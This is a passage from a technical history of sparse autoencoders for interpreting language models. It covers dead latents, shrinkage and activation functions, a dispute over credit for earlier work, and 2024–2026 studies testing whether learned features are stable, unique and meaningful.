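Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether latents helped locate a particular behaviour. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with another name, such as Vanessa, in place of Bob, and copied some of the latents' values from that run into the original one. They could bring the model's predictions close to those for the changed sentence with fewer edits when they edited latents than when they edited principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage.

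The reconstructions still lost a lot of information. When the researchers substituted them for the original vectors in layer 2 of the smaller model, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. As the researchers varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, and no setting stood out. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to divide the activations into sparse parts.

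In the feedforward layers, so many latents died that a dictionary with twice as many latents as units could end up with fewer live latents than units. Separate encoder and decoder weights, as in Anthropic's version, kept more latents alive, and later autoencoders generally used separate weights.

### Larger dictionaries and dead latents

In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active for a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. But the share of dead latents rose steeply with size:

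| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.03 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

One latent in the largest dictionary responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had trained only on text. Such latents showed that the method could find abstract, recognizable features in a large model, which the one-layer study had left open.

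A latent dies when its total is negative for every input. Its output is then always zero, and a rectified unit with zero output passes no correction back to its weights. The units of the 1970s and 1980s that never won a competition had the same problem. In the 2023 study, Anthropic revived dead latents by resampling, which it did at training steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000:

1. Find the latents that have not been active in the last 12,500 steps.
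2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, pick one of these inputs with probability proportional to the square of its loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be chosen.
4. Make the latent's atom point in the direction of that input, and its encoder weights too, but scale the encoder weights to a fifth of the average length for live latents.

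The low encoder weights keep the revived latent from disturbing the others, but resampling still caused sudden jumps in the loss. In 2006, K-SVD had similarly replaced rarely used atoms with badly represented inputs.

Later remedies gave dead latents a continuous learning signal. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) proposed ghost grads as an improvement on resampling. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) added an auxiliary loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones have missed. For example, if the live latents leave an error of (0.3, 0.4), training adjusts the weights of the dead latents with the largest totals so that their combined output comes closer to (0.3, 0.4). Any that become useful can then return to normal operation.

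OpenAI combined this with a simpler measure, initializing each latent's encoder weights to match its atom. Up to 90% of latents died in its experiments without any remedy, but only 7% died in a 16-million-latent autoencoder trained with both.

### Shrinkage

The sparsity penalty also shrinks active latents, as it shrinks the coefficients in sparse coding. Sharkey and others noticed this soon after the first results. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent with an atom of length 1, and the correct value of the latent is 2. With λ set to 1, the loss is

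(2 − z)² + z.

At z = 2 the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 2, but at z = 1.5 the loss is 1.75, the lowest possible. In general, the penalty lowers a single latent by λ/2, or sets it to zero if its correct value is below λ/2. Lowering λ reduces the shrinkage but lets more latents become active.

This happens because one penalty affects both which latents are active and how strong they are. Gated autoencoders, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use one calculation to determine whether a latent is active and another to set its strength. The JumpReLU function achieves a similar separation by outputting zero for any total up to a threshold θ and leaving larger totals unchanged. Training the threshold requires some approximation, because a tiny change in θ usually has no effect on the output and so doesn't show which way to move it.

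OpenAI used the rule from Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder and called it TopK. The rule keeps the k largest totals and needs no penalty. The next table compares these functions for four latents. The ordinary rectified unit has a bias of −0.5, JumpReLU has a threshold of 0.5, and k is 2.

| Function | Totals of 0.3, 0.6, 2 and 3 | Totals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rectified unit | 0, 0.1, 1.5, 2.5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
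| JumpReLU | 0, 0.6, 2, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| TopK | 0, 0, 2, 3 | 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0 |

JumpReLU and TopK both leave the strong totals unchanged. But TopK activates exactly two latents for every input, even when fewer would be enough or more would be better. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* acknowledged that a fixed number was probably not ideal and suggested fixing the average instead. A later variant, BatchTopK, does this.

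In OpenAI's comparisons, all the newer functions gave more accurate reconstructions than ordinary rectified units at the same sparsity, and TopK did best overall. To measure how much of this came from shrinkage, the researchers kept the same latents active in each autoencoder and recalculated their best strengths. The strengths rose on average for rectified units but not for TopK, as expected if only rectified units suffered from shrinkage. The correction closed only part of the gap, so TopK must also have learned better atoms or selected better among them.

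### Sixteen million latents on GPT-4

OpenAI trained its largest autoencoder on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the model. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, an excellent result by the measure Anthropic had used in 2023. But that measure compares the reconstruction with removing the whole residual stream, which ruins the model's predictions, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high percentage. The researchers therefore also compared GPT-4 with the reconstruction in place to language models trained with less computation. It predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computation, so by this stricter standard the autoencoder was missing a good deal of what the model used.

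Accuracy and sparsity do not guarantee meaningful latents either. An unlimited dictionary could use the most extreme form of local code, with a separate atom for every possible activation vector. It would reconstruct each vector perfectly with a single active latent, but its latents would not capture what different inputs have in common.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also describes a flaw in the automated explanations that both 2023 studies had relied on. One feature responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation that predicted activity for every "stop" still scored well. The test contained too few examples of the word in other contexts to reveal the mistake. The problem gets worse as dictionaries grow, because larger dictionaries tend to have rarer and more specific features.

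To catch such mistakes, OpenAI tried explaining latents with short word patterns, a method that takes less compute. It measured how often a latent was active when its pattern predicted activity, and what share of the latent's activations the pattern covered. These figures were 97% and 56% for one latent in GPT-2, and 6% and 5% for another latent. Word patterns can't express most abstract features, so a low score may reflect the limits of the explanation. Still, when the researchers looked at randomly chosen activations instead of the strongest ones, they found that a large share did not yet fit a single meaning, especially in GPT-4.

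## Reuse, renaming or reinvention: the dispute over precedent

OpenAI cited Makhzani and Frey when it adopted TopK. Anthropic cited no earlier version of its method for reviving dead latents, although K-SVD had replaced rarely used atoms in a similar way 17 years earlier. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper argued that colleagues often renamed or repeated work from outside their circle. Others thought the complaint was overstated.

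An earlier device can reappear in later work in three ways. In knowing reuse, researchers take the device from earlier work and document that they did. In renaming, they present an essentially old idea in new terms, which makes it hard for readers of one literature to find the other. In independent reinvention, they arrive at the device without having drawn on the earlier version.

Citations are imperfect evidence of reuse, renaming or reinvention. A citation shows that researchers knew of a work by the time they published, but not that they got the idea from it. Elhage and colleagues thanked two people for pointing them to related work on superposition that they had originally missed, and they added further connections after publication because readers wrote in. A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers worked independently. In 2022 a group published causal scrubbing, a method for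 testing explanations of what a network computes, without citing a closely related line of work on causal abstraction. When a reader later asked about this, one of the group answered that they had known that work well and thought their own was importantly different, but had apparently forgotten to cite it.

### Six devices

| Device | Earlier version | What the later researchers cited | Most likely case |
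|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary learning | Olshausen and Field, 1996; K-SVD, 2006 | Both | Knowing reuse |
| Superposition | Distributed codes, compressed sensing, mixed word senses | All three | Partly renaming, openly acknowledged |
| Keeping the k largest activations | k-sparse autoencoders, 2013 | Makhzani and Frey | Knowing reuse |
| Reviving dead units | Leaky learning, 1985; K-SVD, 2006 | No precedent for resampling | Reinvention |
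| Competition within a layer | Cognitron, 1975; AlexNet, 2012 | Very little, according to Casper | Renaming |
| Running a network backwards | Cognitron, 1975 | No known link to Fukushima's method | Reinvention of the aim |

The evidence that researchers knowingly reused earlier work is clearest for dictionary learning. Anthropic wrote that its decomposition "is not new" and called the underlying problem mathematically identical to classic dictionary learning. Elhage and colleagues had already referred readers to a textbook on the subject. They also noted that neuroscience usually uses dictionary learning to explain how neurons form a sparse code, and that they were reversing this by decomposing activity. That reversal also had precedents in the work on word vectors and BERT, which Anthropic cited in 2023.

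Elhage and colleagues also wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea". The earliest reference they knew of in artificial networks was the work by Arora and colleagues on word senses. They did claim to give the first unambiguous demonstration they knew of that networks represent features in superposition. They said they had found no neuroscience term for features as directions in activation space, but that this might reflect their own ignorance. In 2023, Olah likewise claimed no novelty for the distinction between composition and superposition, thought it quite possible that others had already made it, and asked readers for references.

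Reviving dead units is harder to classify. The author contributions statement in Anthropic's 2023 study credits two researchers with introducing resampling, which suggests that the team regarded the method as its own. Several people worked on both that study and the 2022 superposition paper, which cited K-SVD, so some of the team probably knew the algorithm, though they may not have known about its replacement step, which is a small part of it. The procedures also differ slightly, since K-SVD takes the worst-represented input and Anthropic's method draws one at random, favouring those with high loss. Reinvention is plausible because giving a badly represented input to a unit that does nothing is a fairly obvious remedy.

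Fukushima ran the cognitron backwards, sending activity back through its connections to see what a cell had learned. Le and colleagues, and later Olah, used optimization to search for an image that would strongly excite a chosen unit. The two methods are alike mostly in the question they were meant to answer, so someone who compares only the procedures would call the later one new.

### Casper's charge and the replies

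Casper's main example was vocabulary. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had described representations as entangled when they mix the separate factors behind the data, such as an object's identity and the lighting. A large literature on disentangling them followed. According to Casper, the 2017 and 2020 papers in which Olah and colleagues described polysemantic units mentioned entanglement only once, without a citation, although "entanglement" was then the much more standard term in deep learning. Casper considered the 2022 discussion of related work much more thorough, but thought that two groups were by then working on the same problems under different names.

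The other example was softmax linear units. Casper objected that Elhage and colleagues had made the technique look newer than it was by engaging very little with earlier uses of lateral inhibition, such as local response normalization in AlexNet. AlexNet is a precedent only for the mechanism, because its designers wanted better accuracy rather than more readable units. The cognitron is a closer match, since Fukushima used competition to make cells selective and then examined what each had learned.

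Casper also reported hearing people in the safety community advise newcomers to start projects rather than focus on the literature. In an interpretability survey that Casper co-wrote, safety researchers did a significant part of the work in only four of 21 subsections.

One commenter replied that groups often work on the same idea under different names, and that this can be useful because each brings a slightly different perspective. The commenter added that, with hindsight, a critic can find an uncited precedent for almost any paper. To make a serious charge, the commenter argued, a critic would need to show that someone had claimed a result as new when another paper already contained it, or that better citation would have prevented some confusion. The commenter doubted that any older paper on entanglement had made the same points as Anthropic's with similar experiments.

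Another defended reinvention itself, arguing that people do not see every consequence of what they already know, so a new framing can make an overlooked one obvious, and that working something out again teaches a general way of solving such problems. Casper accepted that reframing can be productive but saw no sign that it had been here, and had found the differences in terminology confusing. Casper also thought the disentanglement literature had produced useful methods for building interpretable models, while the safety community had not.

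There is also a technical objection to treating the ideas as equivalent. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* points out that work on disentanglement almost always assumes fewer important factors than the representation has dimensions. Disentanglement methods may therefore fail when a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

The boundary between the literatures is less clear than this suggests. Anthropic listed k-sparse autoencoders under disentanglement, although Makhzani and Frey had used more units (1,000) than their digit images had pixels (784). Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition might be a major reason why disentanglement is difficult. The observation that one unit can respond to several things is older than both sets of terms. Neuroscientists were discussing it in the 1960s, according to the post on polysemanticity, and Hinton was discussing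 what might cause it in artificial networks by the early 1980s.

Casper was therefore wrong to equate superposition with entanglement, but the complaint about the 2017 and 2020 papers does not depend on the two being the same. Readers of those papers would have had little help finding earlier work on a closely related problem.

An exchange about the 2023 study by Cunningham and colleagues is a more specific example of the gap. A reader listed seven papers, mostly about training networks to have sparse activity or to give short explanations. Two of them kept only the largest activations, a rule OpenAI applied to GPT-4's activations in 2024. One of the study's researchers replied that they had searched the literature on sparse coding and on decomposing activations but had seen almost none of the seven, and promised to add more background. The researchers had missed earlier work, but it was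 about training sparse models rather than the method they used.

### Two communities studying language models

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) explain such gaps through the history of two communities. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been analysing the insides of neural language models since at least 2016, and had a popular workshop from 2018 and a track at their main conference from 2020.

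Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for work on vision models and used it publicly from 2020. He wanted to distinguish the study of internal circuits from the dominant method in that field, which highlighted the pixels that most affected a network's output. Studying circuits was a new approach in vision. In 2021 the researchers behind this work, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where others were already studying units, layers and directions. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers' goals and methods directly continued this earlier language-model research.

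But the newcomers had a different culture. Many came from outside NLP because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they worried it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this community was growing.

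Much of the evidence for the resulting clash comes from social media posts. The NLP researcher Yonatan Belinkov complained that one paper ignored a large body of work from the previous five years, and Jacob Andreas joked about the time of year when people reinvent probing (training a simple classifier to read information from a model's activations). These posts show that NLP researchers were annoyed, but not how often the newcomers missed relevant work.

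One of their examples, activation patching, is easier to check. The technique copies activations from one run of a model into another. A popular 2022 guide to mechanistic interpretability credited it to a paper from that year, but two other groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe also call sparse encoding a longstanding interest of NLP researchers and list seven papers from 2018 to 2023. Anthropic discussed two of them, including SPINE, in its review of earlier dictionary learning. At least one of the others uses sparsity for a different purpose, to find a small set of units to intervene on. The list is therefore better evidence of a shared interest in sparsity than of a neglected precedent for sparse autoencoders.

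The history has other limits. Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge that it depends on events that were barely two years old when they wrote. They assign papers to a community by the lead authors' backgrounds and professional networks, so their conclusion that the division is more cultural than technical follows partly from this method. Saphra's own earlier papers belong to the NLP side. Saphra and Wiegreffe also did not measure how often each community cited the other, and their history starts too late to cover sparse coding's origins in vision research.

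Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, retell this history and conclude that the clash led to productive dialogue and that both sides began to integrate their methods. They rely heavily on Saphra and Wiegreffe and offer little evidence of their own for the reconciliation. They also describe AI safety as the goal that united the two communities, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe treat it as a large part of what set the newcomers apart.

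Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's literature search shows why counting citations would be difficult. They searched the Web of Science database for mechanistic interpretability combined with machine learning and found only 23 publications for 2024. They warn that such databases miss work published on blogs and forums, and that many relevant papers do not use the term.

### From sparse distributed memory to sparse autoencoders

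People can carry ideas between fields without leaving a citation. Trenton Bricken, one of the two people Elhage and colleagues thanked for related work they had missed, is the best-documented example here. His Harvard doctoral thesis, *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks* (2025), begins with a model of human memory and ends with Anthropic's 2023 study, which forms its fourth chapter.

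The memory model is sparse distributed memory, which Pentti Kanerva published in 1988. Each unit has a fixed address. To store a pattern, the model writes it into every unit whose address is close enough to the pattern's own. To recall it, the model pools the contents of the units whose addresses are close to a cue. Only a small fraction of the units take part each time, which limits interference between memories. The model also fits the anatomy of the cerebellum, the brain region that Marr had tried to explain in 1969.

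Bricken and Cengiz Pehlevan showed in 2021 that this form of recall approximates attention, the operation by which a language model draws on other parts of a text. The number of units a stored pattern shares with the cue falls roughly exponentially with the distance between them. In attention, the weight given to a piece of information also grows exponentially with how well it matches.

In the next chapter, Bricken turned the memory model into a network layer that keeps only the k most active units, so that learning a new task would overwrite less of what the network had already learned. Another chapter reports that a network trained to reconstruct images despite added noise became sparse by itself. Its units developed filters like those in the visual cortex, and Bricken compared the results with Olshausen and Field's.

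Bricken therefore knew about sparse coding, the top-k rule and dead units from work outside language models. According to the statement of contributions in Anthropic's study, he was the person who first implemented sparse autoencoders there and argued for using them. He and Adly Templeton were credited with resampling.

Bricken's earlier work on memory is a more likely source than K-SVD for one detail of resampling, though the link is not directly documented. Many training programs keep a running average of recent corrections to each weight. Bricken had found that outdated averages keep changing the weights of inactive units and can cause sudden large changes when the units become active again. Anthropic's procedure resets the averages for every latent it revives. Anthropic also reports that its findings on what produces dead units agree with Bricken's earlier ones.

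Some of the newer researchers also had personal links to the older generation. Bricken thanks Olshausen and Kanerva for making his research visit to Berkeley possible and describes his work as building on theirs. Olshausen helped write the 2021 paper on BERT, commented on Anthropic's 2023 study before publication, and by 2026 was working on sparse autoencoders himself.

Bricken's career does not explain why the whole field adopted sparse autoencoders. Elhage and colleagues had already proposed sparse coding as a way to undo superposition, and Conjecture's researchers responded by testing a sparse autoencoder in 2022. Anthropic credited them with focusing on the method while its own team was still exploring it as one of several options.

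## Testing the expectation of separate, stable concepts, 2024–2026

Researchers who adopted sparse coding to interpret language models expected concepts to be sparse, with only a few present in any one input. They also expected concepts to be separate, so that each could have its own latent. Each concept would correspond to a direction in activation space, and one correct dictionary would list them all. From 2024, researchers tested these expectations by retraining the same autoencoder from different random initializations, changing its size, and applying it to untrained networks.

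### Where the expectations came from

Sparsity has the best-documented link to older work. In its 2023 study, Anthropic described the idea that many of the world's underlying variables are sparse as a long-standing hypothesis, and cited a section headed "Why Sparseness?" in the earlier literature. Elhage and colleagues had cited Olshausen and Field's work on photographs for the same assumption. Those experiments concerned edges, so extending them to concepts in text was an analogy. Anthropic added only that the few language-model features then known also seemed to be sparse.

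The idea that features are directions came mostly from outside sparse coding. Anthropic cited interpretable single units and word vectors, which can be added and subtracted to complete analogies. It reasoned that more complex directions might be built from a "basic set" of directions. Sparse coding suited this idea because its atoms are also directions.

The expectation that concepts would be separate could plausibly have come from Barlow, but the link is undocumented. Each of Barlow's high-level cells stood for something about as complex as the meaning of a word, much like the latents that interpretability researchers hoped to find. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe how neuroscientists moved from single selective cells to whole populations, and argue that research on artificial vision networks later followed a very similar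 path. This parallel does not show that anyone took the expectation from Barlow.

Anthropic's study conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealized set of "true features", and that a smaller one would return a coarser version of the same set. The study took no position on whether models are really made of features or whether features are only a convenient description. Others hoped to list every feature in a model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, connect that goal to the goal of verifying that a model will never lie. Such a check needs a complete list, because a missing feature might be the one that matters.

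In an early test, Anthropic trained two one-layer models from different random starts and an autoencoder on each. For each latent in one autoencoder, it found the latent in the other whose activity correlated most strongly. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' own units. This suggested that many features were not accidents of a single training run, though half of the latents had no match above 0.72.

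### When data determine their dictionary

There was also a mathematical reason to expect one answer. Compressed sensing assumes that the dictionary is already known, which Klindt and colleagues call unrealistic for a trained network. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that sparse data can also determine an unknown dictionary, under these conditions:

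- Every input is an exact weighted sum of at most k of the m atoms, with no noise.
- As in compressed sensing, no two lists of at most k active atoms produce the same input. This is called the spark condition.
- The data include enough sufficiently varied inputs from every possible set of k atoms.

Any dictionary of m atoms that describes the same data exactly, with at most k atoms per input, must then match the original except in the order and scaling of its atoms.

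The overlaps between combinations of atoms reveal the individual atoms. If only one atom is active at a time, the inputs lie on m lines, one in the direction of each atom. If two are active, the inputs lie on planes. The plane of atoms 1 and 2 meets the plane of atoms 1 and 3 in a single line, which is the direction of atom 1.

With random coefficients, k + 1 inputs from each set of k atoms are enough. Six atoms taken two at a time form 15 pairs, so 45 inputs suffice. For 10,000 atoms with ten active at once, the formula gives about 3 × 10^34 inputs, whereas Anthropic trained on 8 × 10^9. The formula gives a sufficient number of inputs, not necessarily the minimum.

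Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, relaxed the conditions so that not every combination of atoms has to occur. For example, if six atoms are arranged in a ring, data from only the neighboring pairs (1–2, 2–3 and so on to 6–1) are enough, because each atom is the only one its two pairs share. Small amounts of noise cause at most proportionally small errors in the atoms. Part of the guarantee holds even if the learned dictionary is too large. In the ring, a dictionary of seven atoms would still have to contain at least five of the six true ones. They also suggested that the edge-like atoms learned from photographs may be "canonical".

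Real activations may not meet these conditions. Autoencoders leave large reconstruction errors, and nobody knows how much of that error is noise. Nobody knows the true number of atoms either, or how many are active at once. No known method efficiently checks the spark condition for a large dictionary.

Related concepts can be hard to separate. If every text about a dog is also about an animal, every combination that includes "dog" also includes "animal". Overlaps between combinations therefore can't isolate the direction for "dog", and replacing that atom with a mixture of the two fits the data equally well.

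The theorems also concern only dictionaries that succeed in describing the data at the required sparsity. Training may stop at one that does not.

### Training the same autoencoder again

Paulo and Belrose tested uniqueness directly by training two autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on one feedforward layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired each latent in one autoencoder with a latent in the other to maximize average similarity, once comparing encoder weights and once comparing atoms. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

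By this standard, the autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. Larger autoencoders on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 latents, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical run appeared in none of the other eight.

Latents found in only one run were harder to explain on average, but many had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its automated explanation scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher who trained only the second autoencoder could have missed the country-name feature.

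Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. Paulo and Belrose attributed the differences to the many local minima of the training objective. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space rather than a universal list of what the model uses.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked more closely at the latents that fail to reappear. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and searched for every latent of one run in the other 95. They called a latent stable if at least 95% of those runs had an atom with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% unstable. The results depended on the type of autoencoder:

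| Type | Active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified units with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |

The newer functions that researchers adopted in 2024 for better reconstruction gave less reproducible results than the old penalty. More training reduced the unstable share, but this share had levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

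Unstable latents contributed less to the reconstruction. They were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this difference by switching off four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, and removing the unstable ones still damaged the reconstruction far less. Explanations of unstable latents mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable latents. Stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader meanings.

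However, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable atoms also accounted well for the unstable atoms of other runs, so the directions of unstable latents were not random. Suppose one run learns three atoms in a plane, at angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another learns atoms at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can describe any vector in the plane with at most two active latents. But the closest atoms in the two sets have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so every latent would count as unstable even though both runs found the same plane.

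Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Eighty features could point in any direction, and the other 20 lay in one plane, which violates the spark condition. The unrestricted features reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time. Features that share a plane can therefore produce the instability, but this does not show that they cause all of it in GPT-2. The unstable atoms there effectively spanned about 60% of the layer's dimensions, which is less than the 80% for stable atoms but still a large share.

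Gerasimov and colleagues also collected stable latents deliberately. They pooled the atoms from several runs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. Instability therefore doesn't justify discarding every latent, though it is a reason to use more than one run.

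### Splitting

Changing the size of a dictionary also changes its concepts. Anthropic's smallest autoencoder, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. An autoencoder with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more. Anthropic called this "feature splitting".

One of the three latents responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. This division reflected a pattern the model had learned: a token made of digits is never followed by another digit, because the tokenizer puts neighbouring digits into one token. The digit latent therefore made further digits much less likely than the letter latent did. The third latent seemed to have no rule until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it and found ordinary text.

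Anthropic saw splitting as support for its conjecture. In its view, small dictionaries summarize groups of true features, and larger ones separate them. But the splits did not form a tree, because some latents merged as others divided. There was also no obvious point at which to stop splitting. One large dictionary had more than a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. A person might regard these as a hundred concepts, or as one word combined with many contexts.

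### Absorption

Splitting can also keep a latent for a broad concept from activating on some instances of that concept. David Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption in 2024. In an example that Paulo and Belrose cite, a latent for words starting with L may not activate on "lion" if another latent exists for that token.

The sparsity objective encourages this. Suppose a model represents "animal" with the direction (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) if the animal is a dog. Two dictionaries describe these vectors exactly:

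| Input | Atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Atoms (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) |
|---|---|---|
| Another animal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| A dog | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |

The first dictionary has the atoms that the model uses, but it represents a dog with two active latents whose sizes add up to 2. The second uses one latent with a size of 1.41, so its penalty is lower. The second dictionary's first latent looks like an animal detector in most examples, but it is inactive for dogs. Someone who used it to find texts about animals would miss the ones about dogs, and checking the reconstruction would not reveal the problem because the reconstruction is accurate.

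Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, to address this problem. The first few latents must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. In the example, suppose the smallest group contains only the animal latent. For a dog, the group's squared error is 1 if the latent is active, because only the dog part is missing, and 2 if it is inactive. Training to reduce this error therefore favors keeping the latent active for dogs, and a later latent can add the dog part, (0, 1).

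The remedy is incomplete even here, because the best single atom for the small group tilts toward the dog direction, by about 6 degrees if one animal in ten is a dog. The researcher also chooses the group sizes, and so partly decides how general the first concepts will be. According to *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), Bussmann and colleagues found that nesting reduced absorption in artificial data with a known tree of features. A related design that trains one dictionary at several levels of sparsity raised the stable share in the GPT-2 experiment from 52% to 72%, while explained variance fell from 89.2% to 87.6%.

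### No canonical units

In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues argued that latents are not canonical units of analysis, meaning that they are not a single set of basic parts that any good analysis would find. They showed that latents vary with dictionary size and that dictionaries of different sizes can be merged. They also showed that a second autoencoder, trained on the atoms of the first, could break the latents down further.

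In the earlier example of four colours and four shapes, suppose a network has eight directions at right angles, one for each colour and shape, and represents a red square as red plus square. A dictionary of eight atoms describes it with two active latents. A dictionary of 16 atoms, one for each combination, needs only one. The larger dictionary is sparser and just as accurate, but a second autoencoder applied to its atoms would break "red square" down into 0.71 times red plus 0.71 times square. Enlarging a dictionary therefore does not always bring it closer to the parts that the network uses, and measuring sparsity and accuracy does not show whether it has.

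Hu and colleagues therefore conclude that latents alone are not enough to determine a model's mechanism. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis and testing it at other levels. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers could still read task information from a population of cells after excluding all the individually selective ones.

### Features that are not single directions

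Some concepts may not fit on one line. If a model represents the days of the week as seven points evenly spaced around a circle, several different dictionaries can reconstruct those points exactly. One has seven atoms and gives each day its own latent. Another has four atoms, pointing up, down, left and right, and uses at most two of them for each day. A third has three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart, and the set can be rotated to any angle.

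None of them has a latent for the circle itself. The model could get from one day to the next by rotating the vector about 51 degrees, which is simple on the circle but looks like seven unrelated substitutions in the seven-atom dictionary. Paulo and Belrose suggest that autoencoders with different starting weights might turn such features into directions in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Usha Bhalla and colleagues made a similar argument in 2026. If a concept has several dimensions and several valid sets of atoms, one should expect runs to disagree.

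This makes instability weaker evidence of failure. Two runs may learn entirely different atoms that still approximate the same shape. But a researcher who inspects the latents one at a time will not see that shape.

### Checks against random networks and misleading cues

Anthropic had already found, using a model with shuffled weights, that latents can be easy to explain even if the model has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this more widely in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a retitled version of the study of randomly initialized transformers mentioned earlier. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared the trained models with versions whose weights they had replaced by random numbers of similar size.

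A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples. It was then given texts with some tokens marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. A random network still gives the same word a consistent vector, so an autoencoder can find latents for particular words.

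In trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features, whereas in random models they kept responding to one or a few. The standard scores did not reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues cite Anthropic's experiment as a case in which automated scores did separate trained from random models, but only one of its two automated tests, the one of next-token effects, did so.

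Reproducibility was a better test than automated explanation scores. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialized GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, but automated explanations could still score highly.

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether latents labeled "reasoning features" respond to reasoning or to words that often accompany it. Several studies had identified such features by looking for latents that were more active on step-by-step solutions than on other text, but these solutions also contain more words like "wait" and "therefore". In each of 22 configurations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents with the largest differences in activity and inserted a few of the tokens that most activated each latent into text without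 reasoning. Depending on the configuration, this activated 45% to 90% of the latents.

For the remaining latents, a language model wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated them. It also rephrased reasoning texts so that the latents no longer activated. No latent passed all the tests.

Ma and colleagues proposed a mechanism based on the sparsity penalty. Suppose a reasoning text contributes a cue of strength 1 in one direction, such as the presence of "wait", and 100 other components of strength 0.1 whose pattern varies from text to text. The cue and the other components have the same total squared strength. If the penalty lowers every coefficient by 0.15, the cue's coefficient falls to 0.85 and the others fall to zero. Sparse coding would then keep the cue and lose most of the reasoning, even with a perfect dictionary.

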